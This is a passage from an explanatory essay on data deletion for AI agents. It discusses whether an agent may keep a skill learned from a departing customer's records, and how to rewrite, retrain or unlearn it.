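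But the same reasoning favours removal if he was the only source. The retrain standard, which Bourtoule and colleagues also use, has no exception for useful lessons, and an agent that never saw his records wouldn't have the skill. The FTC's orders to destroy models rest on a similar idea, that a company shouldn't keep what it gained from data it had no right to use, although a customer who agreed and later changed his mind is in a different position. A rare skill can also reveal its source. If only one shop in the country sells antique clocks, advice on false claims about them could identify that shop, and its methods may be a trade secret. And if companies could keep every lesson, they would have a reason to turn customers' data into skills before anyone asked for deletion.

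A reasonable test is whether the agent would have had the skill without the departing user's data. This lets the agent keep most ordinary skills, but it works awkwardly when users leave one at a time. If ten shops taught the agent the same lesson, it loses the skill only when the tenth leaves. The company therefore has to keep count of the remaining sources, or the agent will still have the skill after all ten have left.

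To keep a skill that passes this test, the company should rewrite it from the remaining sources, because an edited version of the old file may still contain details from his shop. Someone should also check whether the new version could identify him. If no sources remain, the company has to remove the skill and any later skills built on it. It can then let the agent relearn the skill from public guidance, or from shops that agree to teach it. For the island agents, learning from scratch took up to 30 hours. The company should judge removal by whether the agent performs like one that never had his records, since a capable model may recognise many false claims without any training on them.

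If the skill is in a shared model's weights, the company can't rewrite one file and delete another. It would have to retrain the model without his records, or retrain only the part that used them if the training data was split into shards, and then check whether the skill remains. Approximate unlearning can't reliably remove the records and keep the skill, because it often damages related abilities and can leave the records recoverable.
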